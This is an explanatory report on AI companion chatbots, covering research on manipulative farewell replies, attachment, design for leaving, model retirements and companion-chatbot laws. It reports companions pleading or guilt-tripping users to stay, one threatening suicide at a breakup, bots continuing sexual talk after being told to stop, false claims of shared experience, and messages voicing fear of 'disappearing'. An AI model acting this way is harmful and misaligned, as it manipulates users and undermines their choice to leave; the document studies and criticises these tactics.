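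The most thoroughly studied tactic appears when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) began with an audit of six popular apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with each companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers sorted the 200 replies from each app.

In the audit, 59 per cent of replies to a user's goodbye were judged manipulative at PolyBuzz, 57 per cent at Talkie, 31 per cent at Replika, 26.5 per cent at Character.ai and 13.5 per cent at Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without them. The "user" was a model that had only just started talking to the apps, so the audit shows what they sent to new users in 2025, but not how often they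 sent manipulative replies to people who had used them for a year.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. Each participant received a randomly assigned reply and could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
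| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every appeal kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The differences in time ranged from 0.38 to 1.02 standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

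Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot had "one more thing" to say, and anger helped explain the extra messages for all five appeals. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Guilt had no measurable effect, though people may feel little guilt towards a chatbot they have just met. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to an appeal. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 per cent they were polite about it, including one participant who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

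These results are strong evidence of influence and fairly strong evidence of manipulation, because people stayed without enjoying it more, and mostly while trying to leave. But the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so the appeals didn't override people's own decision to leave. The comparison also favours the most effective tactic, because "One more thing" invites an answer while "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation. A friend who remembered something at the door would probably delay people too. A fairer test would include an honest reply that also invites an answer, such as asking whether to save the user's shopping list.

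The extra time people stayed was also short, averaging at most about 80 seconds, and all of them could leave. For someone who says goodbye three times a day, that would add about four minutes, which is an imposition but not dependence.

A follow-up with 1,160 people found that "one more thing" worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic doesn't depend on an established relationship. In another study, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply and 74 after the pretend grab, but only 43 after "one more thing", even though readers recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company therefore can't rely on cancellations to learn that its most effective appeal is a bad idea.

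### What the interviews add

Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants encountered far stronger appeals than those in the experiment. One woman's AI companion had become possessive, insulting her and telling her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it said it would kill itself. This frightened her enough that she avoided AI relationships afterwards. Another participant had finished her exams and no longer needed her companion's support, but its farewell made her wonder whether to keep the app.

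The interviews show that such things happen and how they feel, but not how common they are. Of the 16 participants, 13 shared excerpts from their chats. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so people with a dramatic story were probably more likely to take part. Interviews also can't show what the same people would have done with a different companion, or with none.

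These accounts also don't show what a company intended. Chen and Hiniker describe the systems as designed to keep users, and companies do have a financial motive to design them that way. But another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. The platform was still responsible for letting it send that message, though failing to prevent the message calls for a different explanation from planning it. Several participants were in relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which their makers don't sell mainly as romantic partners.

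### How attachment develops

A lasting attachment to an AI is no cause for alarm if the user keeps benefiting from it. Kirk and colleagues therefore tracked "liking", the pleasure people took in the AI, separately from "wanting", their desire to continue. In addictions, people can come to want something more while enjoying it less.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than at first and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones.

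Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that there was one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who also talked about emotional topics instead of politics.

This is an early warning sign at most. The pattern is based on the direction in which a person's ratings moved, so even a small change may count. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad that something is ending even if they could have stopped earlier. No participant had to try to cut down their use. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend time saying goodbye to their AI, which shows some attachment but could also reflect politeness. Participants were twice as likely to do this after a month as people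 in a separate group were after one conversation, so politeness probably doesn't explain all of it.

Some of the attachment comes from the users themselves. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, and 110 of them then talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot with no special companion design. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. People who are used to having a companion may therefore come to treat an ordinary assistant as one.

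In the survey that preceded the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33 per cent of British adults said they had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products. Four per cent did so daily.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra and Hernandez, 2025) reports a larger increase in perceived attachment to AI, of 33 percentage points in its active-use group. This figure isn't comparable with the 6-point difference in sadness that Kirk and colleagues found, because it measures change over time, while theirs compares a warm AI with a cold one. Participants in the active-use group also became more comfortable seeking personal help from AI and using it to manage stress, which some of them may have considered a benefit.

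### What users gain

Relief from loneliness is the best-known benefit. De Freitas and colleagues report that conversations with AI companions relieved loneliness in their earlier research, mainly because users felt heard. In one of those studies, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt slightly better just after talking to a warm version of the AI than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, though this advantage shrank over the month.

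These benefits are worth having even though health was no better after a month, just as a painkiller can be worth taking even if it doesn't cure the condition. Temporary relief becomes a problem if it replaces treatment that would have worked. Kirk and colleagues found a hint of this problem, since people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was a little better. The emotional group therefore seems to have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm, though people weren't randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them.

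A chatbot can also feel safer than a person. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) reports on interviews with seven students, who valued being able to express feelings without being judged or burdening anyone. One said there was no worry about "hurting the feelings of the AI". That safety disappears if the chatbot starts to plead for reassurance, so a company that makes its chatbot express needs may undermine one of the reasons people use it.

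The same safety could make a companion a good place to rehearse a hard conversation. A woman who has to tell her manager that she is leaving can try three openings, get flustered and start again. This benefit is plausible but needs its own test, because people who feel prepared may still not have the conversation. Researchers could ask a random half of participants to practise with a companion, then count how many in each half spoke to their manager within a fortnight.

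Rehearsing a conversation with an AI can also turn into delegating it. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude for every line of a romantic conversation and sent each one almost unchanged, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. A user who practises in her own words may need less help next time, but these users showed no sign of learning to write such messages themselves.

The benefit may be greatest for people who have nobody else. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 20-year-old man with autism, felt that his family didn't understand him. His companion said that it was autistic too and that its family hadn't understood it either. This was false, but he said the app helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. A trial that averages over the general population can miss a large benefit to someone like him, or serious harm to a small group of vulnerable users.

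### Does heavy use mean a loss of choice?

The best-known evidence for measuring lost choice in hours of use comes from a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot, exchanging more than 300,000 messages. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

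The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. They detected no significant effect of the type of chatbot or topic on any of these. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever version they had. People who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it more as a friend, also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it.

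The trial randomised the kind of chatbot but let participants choose how much to use it, so the link between heavy use and worse results is only a correlation. Such a link can appear even when use has no effect. In an invented example, 1,000 people have a companion app that doesn't affect loneliness, and 300 of them are lonely. Lonely people have more empty evenings, so 60 per cent of them become heavy users, compared with 20 per cent of the others. As a result, 56 per cent of heavy users are lonely, compared with 18 per cent of other users.

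| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| Light users | 120 | 560 | 18% |

Heavy users are three times as likely to be lonely, and taking the app away would leave them exactly as lonely as before.

The OpenAI and MIT researchers reduced this problem by accounting for how lonely and dependent people were at the start, but they couldn't remove it. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both use the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier. Participants who were very lonely at the start also tended to be less lonely at the end, but the researchers point out that extreme scores often drift back towards the average by themselves. Someone who joins a study in an unusually bad week may feel better a month later whatever she does.

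Choice can also distort estimates of benefit. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compares emotional conversations with an AI and with a person. According to its title, AI support is better only when people choose it, yet it shifts their preferences even when they don't. If so, volunteers' satisfaction with an AI companion is weak evidence of how well it would suit someone whose insurer offered it in place of a counsellor.

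One way to isolate the effect of use is to randomise encouragement. A company could offer a random half of its users help with cutting down, then compare everyone in the two halves, whether or not they accepted:

**effect of one hour's use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in hours used**

Suppose the half who received the offer used the app three hours less a week and finished 0.06 points less lonely on a four-point scale. Each weekly hour of use would then add 0.02 points of loneliness. This estimate is valid only if the offer affects loneliness solely by reducing use. If the offer also prompted people to call a friend, the estimate would overstate the app's harm.

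Even a harmful effect wouldn't prove that users had lost their choice, since people knowingly do many things that are bad for them. Heavy use can also be what someone wants. A widower who talks to an AI companion for two hours every evening may have considered the alternatives and prefer this one. The test of his choice is whether he could stop if he changed his mind.

Users' approval at the time isn't enough to judge how a system affects their choices, because users in Anthropic's data gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked misleading them. A better measure would compare how much people use a companion in a week with how much they said beforehand, when they were calm, that they wanted to use it. The young man who thought his $40 was well spent shows why both what people want and what they do need to be measured. He valued companions, but he also told Chen and Hiniker that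 he had wanted to leave the platform Kindroid and, at least for a time, couldn't stick to his decision because its characters seemed so alive.

Short trials can also miss slow effects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of a warm AI on emotional health, compared with a cold one, ran from 0.05 SD worse to 0.05 SD better. A loss or gain of 0.03 SD in a month would fit within that range. If either continued at the same rate, it would reach 0.36 SD in a year. Most people would consider a loss of that size worth preventing.

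The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. The dilemma is easier to resolve for some features of AI companions than for others. A user loses almost nothing if her companion stops pleading with her to stay when she says goodbye, even if the pleas turn out to be fairly harmless. But limiting her hours because of a correlation that her loneliness might explain could take away the only company she has.

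## Designing companions that users can direct and leave

Suppose the woman with the job interview is just installing her companion app. The company has already chosen settings that largely determine how freely she can direct the app and later leave it. Much of the research on these settings consists of interviews, online posts and prototypes, so the argument for a particular design is often stronger than the measurements supporting it.

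### The first conversation

Before a new user types anything, a companion app should tell them what it is, what it remembers and who can read that. It should also tell them that the company may one day change or withdraw the model behind the companion, because someone who learns this only after a year of use has much more to lose.

A companion's romantic behaviour should be off until the user turns it on. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, using 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. None of the interviewees reported setting out to find a partner. Some had first used the chatbot for job applications or creative writing, and a few said that their companion had suddenly called them "wife" or "husband". Those few took this as the start of the relationship,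 but someone who only wanted help with a CV might find it an unwelcome advance.

Some teenagers seem to have had worse experiences. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. One user set up a character as a parent, and the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told a chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue. The researchers couldn't verify anyone's age, and people who post about a problem aren't typical users. But the posts show why a setting on the first screen is of little use unless the app enforces it in every later conversation.

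### Memory that the user can edit

Users should at least be able to see a list of the facts a companion has stored and delete them. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes a more careful design, in which the companion may recall only what the user has confirmed in their own words. Each memory also records any corrections, whether and how often the companion may bring it up, and when it expires. The whole feature is off by default.

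For example, the user might save "Job interview on Thursday", let the companion ask about it once that evening, and set the memory to expire on Sunday. If the interview goes badly, she can withdraw the permission before the companion asks. Ordinary memory systems retrieve whatever seems relevant, but Verì points out that a relevant memory can still be unwelcome. A quarrel with her sister is relevant on the sister's birthday, but she may not want to be reminded of it then.

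Verì is an independent researcher, and his system is only partly built. He has specified how deletion should work but hasn't confirmed that it reaches every copy. He and one other person used the system for about a month, and none of the problems on his checklist arose, though nobody tried to provoke them. The design is therefore useful as a list of settings to offer users, but there is almost no evidence yet about their effects.

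The system can also record signs that a user may be vulnerable. Researchers can see these labels but the user can't, which is a gap in the design because she has no way to correct them. Keeping the labels from the companion makes sense, since it shouldn't treat a bad week as a diagnosis.

### Warmth, messages and other people

ChatGPT already lets users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. A companion app could offer separate settings for different kinds of warmth, since a user may enjoy jokes and affection without wanting the companion to claim it had a childhood or complain of loneliness. The company would still choose the default settings, and it has a financial reason to choose those that produce the most attachment. In the British trial of warm and cold models, moderate warmth produced the most attachment.

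The user could let the companion message her first about anything, only about things she has asked it to follow up on, or not at all. She could also set a weekly maximum and quiet hours. In Verì's design, the system can decide not to send a message at a scheduled time. A company that rewards its staff for increasing daily use will find that hard to accept.

The app also needs a pause button that stops all messages for a week but keeps the memories, so she can find out what life is like without the companion. The app shouldn't make her feel guilty for taking the break. Namvarpour and colleagues report that some chatbots acted upset when a user announced an absence. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it wasn't real.

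A companion can also make it easier to turn to other people. Another user in the same posts had practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then felt confident enough to confess to a crush. After a rehearsal, the app could offer the option of calling the person the user had practised talking to. Users should choose whom the app may suggest and when, because it could otherwise keep recommending, for example, a sister who treats them badly.

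Making those choices early would help. One user described having a panic attack when she woke up to find the site unavailable. If an app had already asked her to name two people she could call, it could show their names on its error page.

### The last word on feelings

A companion that adapts its tone has to guess what its user feels. If she sends three short replies, it may conclude that she is sad and console her when she is tired. "Affective sovereignty" is the proposal that people should remain the final interpreters of their own emotions. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, an essay by the person who proposed it, traces the idea to an automated video interview that scored a job candidate as lacking enthusiasm. She had been nervous, and in her culture restraint is a sign of respect, but she could not contest the score.

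The proposal changes what the system tries to minimise:

**total risk = prediction error + cost of contradicting the user + penalty for manipulation**

Under this rule, a system that is unsure should ask instead of asserting. The user can then confirm its guess, correct it or decline to answer. Three measures show whether the system respects her answers:

- The *Interpretive Override Score* is how often the system contradicts what the user says she feels.
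- The *After-correction Misalignment Rate* is how often it repeats a mistake that she has already corrected.
- *Affective Divergence* is the gap, over time, between the range of feelings that the system infers and the range that she reports. It would be large if the app recorded twelve sad evenings and three tired ones in a month when she reported the reverse.

In a simulation without real users, the safeguards cut the override score from 32.4 to 14.1 per cent and repeated mistakes from 36.4 to 13.2 per cent. A planned study with 48 people had not yet taken place.

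The system also left about 70 per cent of decisions to the simulated user, which makes the result hard to interpret. A system that said nothing on a random 70 per cent of occasions would contradict people on about 10 per cent of all occasions instead of 32. The fall to 14.1 per cent is therefore impressive only if the score excludes the occasions when the system deferred. The author regards frequent deferral as a form of respect, but a user who has to explain her feelings seven times out of ten will probably tire of it, as people tire of approval requests. The companion could often avoid the problem by not naming her feelings at all.

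People sometimes misread their own feelings, and a friend who says "you seem angry" can be right. The proposal allows for this by letting the companion offer its guess as a question. Once the user has rejected the guess, the companion shouldn't store it or keep acting on it. If she says she is fine but describes a plan to harm herself, the app should still offer help because of the plan, without overruling her account of what she feels.

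### Leaving

When a user says goodbye, the companion should say goodbye and stop, because appeals to stay keep people talking after they have tried to leave. If the app has a practical question, such as whether to save the conversation, it can show the question on the screen in plain text instead of having the character ask it.

A user who leaves for good has several decisions to make, and the app should let her make them separately. She may want to stop paying but keep her history, or keep a copy and delete everything else. The export should contain her conversations, the companion's memories and her settings, in a file she can read without the app. Before deletion, the company should tell her what it will delete, including backups, and by what date.

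Giving a user two weeks to reverse her decision to leave would protect her from a choice made on a bad night. The companion must stay silent during that time, or the delay becomes another chance to persuade her to stay. Namvarpour and colleagues also call for emotional support for people who leave. A short page written by a person, with advice on grief and a helpline number, would be a cheap start.

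### When the provider changes the companion

A user can choose every setting well and still lose her companion if the company replaces the model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind many ChatGPT companions, with little warning. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but restored GPT-4o only for paying users.

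A third of the discussion in the Reddit community that Lee and colleagues studied consisted of reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them. The mood had been slowly improving before GPT-5 and slowly worsened afterwards, and posts expressed less and less sense of control. These shifts were small, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the stricter safety limits that users also noticed. One survey respondent described the companion as "lobotomized", while another welcomed the change because the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

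Many people responded by trying to rebuild their companions. They kept "memory documents" about the relationship, wrote instructions describing the old personality, or moved the companion to a rival such as Claude or Grok. Some companions had generated messages requesting such documents or expressing fear of "disappearing", and these messages often strengthened the bond.

Exporting data lets users move, but it can't carry over the model's way of writing. In November 2026, users made this complaint again about a later model, GPT-5.6, saying that moving documents and settings didn't reproduce the rhythm of the old conversations, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声*.

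GPT-4o remained available for about six months after its return. The table shows what happened next to it and the models that replaced it. The API is the service developers use to build on OpenAI's models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| 16 February 2026 | Scheduled end of API access to the chat version, chatgpt-4o-latest |
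| 11 March 2026 | GPT-5.1 leaves ChatGPT |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled end of API access to the first version of GPT-4o |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5 is due to leave the API |
| 14 January 2027 | The two remaining general versions of GPT-4o are due to leave the API |

OpenAI (2026) said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more personality and more control over tone. The share was small partly because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, and 0.1 per cent of 100 million people is still 100,000. But OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT only 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had rebuilt a companion on it had to start again.

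Individuals who had built a relationship with GPT-4o had the least time to prepare for its retirement. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice in January. Under its deprecation policy, developers are supposed to get at least six months' notice for a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster change, although they got three months for the last versions of GPT-4o. Companies and universities can switch some older models back on for a limited time under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

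OpenAI has since become more predictable about retiring models. It gave GPT-5.6 users about four weeks' notice and said it will generally retire models two generations back, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. A companion that depends on one ChatGPT model therefore has a limited life, and its user should know this from the start.

Some users still want GPT-4o back. A petition to keep it in ChatGPT drew more than 20,000 signatures, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. On 7 October 2026, a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) while keeping the training data and methods secret. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that he argues OpenAI says the model is too old to keep,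 but also that it is too valuable to release.

Publishing the weights would let anyone able to run the model use it without depending on OpenAI. But OpenAI could never correct the published copies of a model known for flattery. ASCII reports a more modest request from Reddit users, who want old models kept in a menu, with usage limits or an extra charge if necessary. A company that can't afford this could at least run both models side by side for a few months, so that users can compare them, move what they want and say goodbye.

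### Protecting users from their own wishes

A user's wishes can conflict. On Sunday afternoon, she might decide to stop talking to her companion at eleven on weeknights, but at five to midnight on Tuesday, she wants to carry on. Cutting her off would override what she wants now, while letting her continue would ignore what she decided when she was calm.

The case for doing what she wants on Tuesday is that she is an adult and may have a good reason, such as bad news that evening. A company can't easily tell her from someone who has lost control. OpenAI promised a version of ChatGPT for adults, based on "treating adults like adults", when it retired GPT-4o. It abandoned this "adult mode" in March 2026, partly because of concerns about companionship, according to Lee and colleagues. Some of their interviewees suspected that safety limits protect companies from liability more than they protect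 users.

The argument for following Sunday's wish over Tuesday's is that the product helped create Tuesday's. An app that always follows the latest request works against people like the young man who, for a time, couldn't stick to his decision to leave Kindroid.

Companies can set limits in different ways:

| Who sets the limit | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | She chooses eleven o'clock | It enforces her own decision | People who need a limit may never set one |
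| The company, as a default | The app suggests a break after an hour unless she turns this off | It reaches people who never open the settings | The company's guess will be wrong for many |
| The company, with no way out | The app closes after two hours | Nobody can dismiss it | It treats a contented widower like someone who can't stop |

Limits that users set are the best starting point for adults, but users need some protection against dropping them when tempted. In Yan's study of permission rules, people often approved actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Showing users a "Continue anyway?" prompt when they reach a nightly limit could lead to the same result. The app could instead apply stricter limits immediately and looser ones only from the next morning, so that users can still change their minds, but not during a late-night session. Crisis help should stay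 available whatever the limit.

Every setting needs a default. The company should choose the option that does less harm when it is wrong and let the user change it in one step.

Imposed limits on the companion's behavior, such as a ban on pleading with users who say goodbye, are easier to justify than imposed limits on the user's hours. Some adults may enjoy a jealous character in a story and can ask for one, but the story should still end when they leave.

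The case for imposed limits is stronger for children, but a limit can still be too broad. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, some users supported sensible limits and a block on sexual material for younger users. Others objected to losing the whole app. One user had relied on it to manage mental health problems until an age restriction locked them out.

There are reasons to doubt both common kinds of reminder, though reminders seem like a compromise and some laws now require them. A reminder that the companion is an AI can correct a false belief, but many attached users already know this. Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing the chatbot was artificial didn't prevent guilt, grief or distress.

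People may learn to dismiss suggestions to take a break. In a loosely comparable case, Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often after answering many approval requests. A user who asked for a reminder may welcome it, but the finding suggests that a few reminders at times the user has chosen will work better than one every half-hour.

A company can test whether reminders help people keep to the hours they planned by giving reminders to a random half of the users who want to try them. It shouldn't count a fall in use as a success unless it brings people closer to their planned hours.

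Suppose a woman plans to use her AI companion for five hours a week but uses it for nine. With reminders she uses it for eight, so the gap between her planned and actual use shrinks from four hours to three. A widower plans fourteen hours and uses exactly that, but the reminders irritate him and he cuts back to eleven, three hours below his plan. Average use has fallen by two hours, but only the woman is closer to what she wanted.

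### Testing the design

The company should test the finished app as well as the model, because the message scheduler or the memory can stop the app from doing what was promised even when the model's replies are consistent with the promise.

The simplest test is to send the companion scripted farewells, as in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. A company should send them from accounts with months of history and include cheerful, upset and final goodbyes. People from outside the product team should then sort the replies. Even if none of 200 replies contained an appeal to stay, the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, or slightly more than one appeal a month for someone who says goodbye three times a day.

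Requests for less contact take longer to test because the app may lose them when it shortens old conversations. The tester types "Please don't message me this week", "Don't mention my sister" or "Stop calling me darling", records whether the companion complains and whether it complies, and keeps checking for two weeks. To test deletion, she can tell the companion that her aunt keeps bees, delete that memory, and later ask for birthday present ideas for her aunt. If the companion suggests a beekeeping book, the app has kept some of the deleted information.

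Published benchmarks cover more models but fit companions less well. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support a person's ability to shape her own future. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model graded each reply, starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault.

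| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and says she will act on it | 39.2% |
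| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The grading is reasonably consistent. In a check with 468 people, the grading model agreed more closely with the average human score than individual people did. But every test is a single message, so the benchmark can't detect pressure that builds over weeks. The newest models it covers date from 2025, and most people now use later ones.

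The test of social boundaries is the hardest to apply to a companion. A model loses points if it accepts a relationship with the user, doesn't mention the dangers of emotional dependence, or promises something it can't do, such as checking in on the user. But a companion app may be able to check in, and its user has knowingly asked for a relationship. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people would consider a low score appropriate for such a product. The test of important decisions fits better, because a companion shouldn't decide whether its user leaves her job, even if she is attached to the companion.

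The boundary scores still show how much a model can change between versions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored between 89 and 94 per cent, and its Claude 4 models between 12 and 24 per cent. A companion company that rents its model from another firm could see a change like that overnight, so it should run its own tests on each new version before moving users to it. If the new version pleads with users when they say goodbye, or brings up the sister again, the company can keep the old one running while it fixes the problem.

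## What companion chatbot laws require

Nearly all American companion chatbot laws require the company to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond when a user mentions suicide. Newer laws in New York and California also limit how a chatbot may behave, mainly towards children. Whether an app may plead with a user to stay now depends on where the user lives and whether the company knows the user's age, and rules that help adults leave are rare.

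### Which chatbots the laws cover

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, has applied since 5 November 2025. *Section 1700 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition joins these criteria with "and", so an app that discusses feelings only when the user raises them might not be covered.

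Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second law, bill S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It adds an Article 48, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is much broader than the first law. It covers any generative AI that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). ChatGPT fits that description. Tools for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, so the law covers a homework helper that will also chat about football.

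California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, a general assistant may qualify even if its maker never sold it as a companion.

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Five cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

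China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that provide the public with continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. This definition comes from シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the rules. Five government bodies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued the rules jointly.

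### Disclosure and crisis response

Under Article 47, the company must tell every user that they aren't communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California's SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. It is doubtful whether such reminders work.

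California is about to drop that reminder. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's duties to known minors with a longer set. But according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the deletion of the old duties has no delayed date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, while most of the new duties start on 1 July. For those six months, California's companion laws will apparently protect children less than they do now.

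Crisis rules are more uniform. All twelve states require a protocol for detecting when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and referring them to help, such as a hotline. According to Tobey and colleagues, most of the laws make this a condition of offering the chatbot. Oregon also requires "additional intervention", based on clinical practice, for users who keep expressing such thoughts after the referral.

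From July 2027, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will harm herself must do one of two things under California law. It must notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, unless that could put her in serious danger, or connect her directly to a crisis line. Giving her only a phone number will not be enough.

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's Article 47, with penalties of up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

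### Features that New York and California bar

Article 48 forbids companies to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. A feature is unsafe if the chatbot at any point does one of the following:

1. suggests that it is a human or living character, or has human emotions
2. implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over her
3. presents something as its personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal
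4. flatters the user
5. asks about her emotions without being prompted
6. uses health or personal information that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship in some other way that the attorney general has listed in regulations
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
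10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
11. puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
12. produces sexually explicit material.

The first item would also cover chatbots that aren't companions. For example, a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson presents itself as a human character.

SB 1119 covers much of the same conduct, but more narrowly. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot must not ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. SB 1119 restricts praise only if it is excessive and out of proportion to the context.

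California also regulates the default settings for children. A chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications must be off, each session is limited to one hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. However, once a child turns 16, a company may turn memory on if it has effective safeguards.

### Three replies to a 15-year-old

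Suppose the California and New York laws are both fully in force, and a company knows that one of its users is 15. She asks for comments on a history essay, and the chatbot writes, "I think the opening is your strongest paragraph." California's law allows this because the praise is modest and relevant. Under New York's law, "I think" presents the comment as a personal opinion, and the praise might count as flattery. The company could have the chatbot write "The opening states your argument clearly" instead. She would get the same help, but it is hard to see how the change would protect her.

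A few days later she asks about algebra, and the chatbot begins, "Last week you said you weren't sleeping. How are you feeling today?" New York bars this question both because it is unprompted and because it uses health information from an earlier session. In California, the chatbot wouldn't normally remember her remark unless a parent had turned memory on.

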